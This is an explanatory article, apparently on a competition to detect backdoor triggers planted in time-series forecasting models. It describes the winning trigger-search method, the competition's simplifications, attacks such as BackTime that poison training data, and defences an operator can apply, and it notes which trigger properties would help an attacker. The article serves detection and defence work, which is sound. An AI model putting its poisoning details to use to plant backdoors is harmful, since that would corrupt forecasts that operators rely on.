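The winner, Ambros Marzetta, assumed that people had designed the triggers and would have chosen simple, conspicuous shapes. The method tries 35 shapes, such as steps, lines and square waves, in different channels and at five positions in the input. For each guess δ, it measures the response, meaning the difference between the forecasts with and without δ. The score is the size of the response divided by the size of the difference between the response and δ. A good guess has a large response that closely copies it. This score also rules out the blank guess, which a forecaster copies perfectly but which has no effect.

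The method then refines the best guess in three ways. It tries small changes, such as stretching, shifting or smoothing it. It uses gradient descent, which follows the slope of the score towards better guesses, with the guess inserted at many random positions in clean data. Finally, it repeatedly replaces the guess with the forecaster's response:

δ_new = f_p(X + δ) − f_p(X)

This works because the forecaster copies its trigger, so it responds to the true trigger with the same trigger. Suppose the true trigger is a smooth bump of height 0.05 and the current guess is a ragged bump of height 0.04. The forecaster might respond with a cleaner bump of height 0.047, and then respond to that with one of height 0.049. Each round brings the guess closer to the trigger the forecaster learned, without any formula for what a good trigger looks like.

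The replacement only works from a good starting guess. A blank guess produces a blank response, and a poor one may fade towards zero or settle on another pattern. Marzetta found the replacement very effective for some triggers but still needed gradient descent for accuracy. The last step sets a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

The method also recovered a random jagged oscillation, a trigger that would be hard to guess. Triggers with a narrow central shape were harder to locate in time, because the forecasting models also responded to slightly shifted versions of them. This suggests that a trigger may still work if it arrives a step or two late, which would help an attacker.

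### What made the search easier than a real one

Competitors knew that the trigger was 75 steps long, that the attacker had added it to the signal, and that the forecast would copy it. They also had the clean forecaster and data. Each model had at most one trigger, with the same shape every time, in only three channels. The organisers also dropped triggers that the forecaster failed to learn and avoided shapes that were very hard to locate in time.

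Copying is probably the most important of these simplifications. BackTime's trigger is a small zigzag and its target pattern is a cone, so replacing a guess with the response would produce something like a cone, and the search would not converge on the trigger. The winner's score would also favour the wrong patterns, because it is higher when the trigger resembles the response. BackTime's trigger also changes with recent readings, so there is no single waveform to reconstruct.

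The formulas for the two best methods use the poisoned forecaster and clean data but not the clean forecaster, which may therefore have mattered less. Kotowski and colleagues had expected some entries to compare the two models' weights, but none of the top teams whose methods they could describe did so. If these searches work without a clean reference model, they could also be used on a forecaster whose supplier provides none.

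The test for false alarms was weak because it included only one clean model, too few to show how often a search would report a trigger where none exists. The top three teams correctly reported no trigger in that model, but the second-placed team set its answer to zero by hand because its search repeatedly failed to converge.

Kotowski and colleagues propose that later competitions use BackTime or BadTime triggers, several triggers per model, varying delays and a limit on computing time. The original competition still accepts late entries. Nguyen and colleagues also cite *TrojanScope*, a method for detecting backdoors in forecasters. The *TrojanScope* paper was withdrawn from the ICLR 2026 conference.

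### What an operator can do now

The easiest defences to put in place protect the data. An operator can keep dated copies that nobody can alter, record the source of each channel, and set aside some recordings from before outsiders had access. The operator can then remove a suspect period and retrain, and will have the trusted windows that many defences need. The operator can also search each channel of new data for near-duplicates, using the distance measure from TimeGuard. Nguyen and colleagues used that measure only to choose training data, so the false alarm rate of such a search is unknown, and an engineer would have to check the matches.

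Retraining on the whole history is safer than continuing to train an old model on recent data alone. The competition's organisers poisoned half of the data they used for the update, but this was only one thirtieth of the whole dataset. Diluting the poison this way is not enough by itself, because BackTime works when it poisons 3% of time steps. An operator who trains on outside data could therefore also use TimeGuard, whose code is public, after checking how much accuracy their own forecaster loses. With many hundreds of channels, the hours TimeGuard adds to training may rule out daily updates but not monthly ones.

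Before accepting a model from someone else, the operator can run a search like the winner's, which takes about 17 minutes per model. If it finds a pattern, engineers can check whether the pattern matches a known manoeuvre or command. If the pattern has no innocent explanation, rejecting the model is safer than trying to repair it. The search covers only backdoors that copy their trigger, so a model in which it finds nothing could still contain another kind.

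After deployment, the operator can run the last trusted version of the forecaster beside the new one and investigate when their forecasts differ sharply on the same input. In the competition, the clean forecaster did not repeat the triggers that its poisoned copies did, so this comparison would have exposed them. Neither team tested it as a defence, and it would work less well against BackTime, whose target pattern stays close to the last real reading. It would also raise false alarms when the new version had correctly learned something new.

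The remaining protections are outside the model. Authenticating sensor data makes a trigger harder to insert, although signatures don't stop interference with the sensor itself. An operator can also limit how much one forecast may change a schedule, and replan as real measurements arrive.
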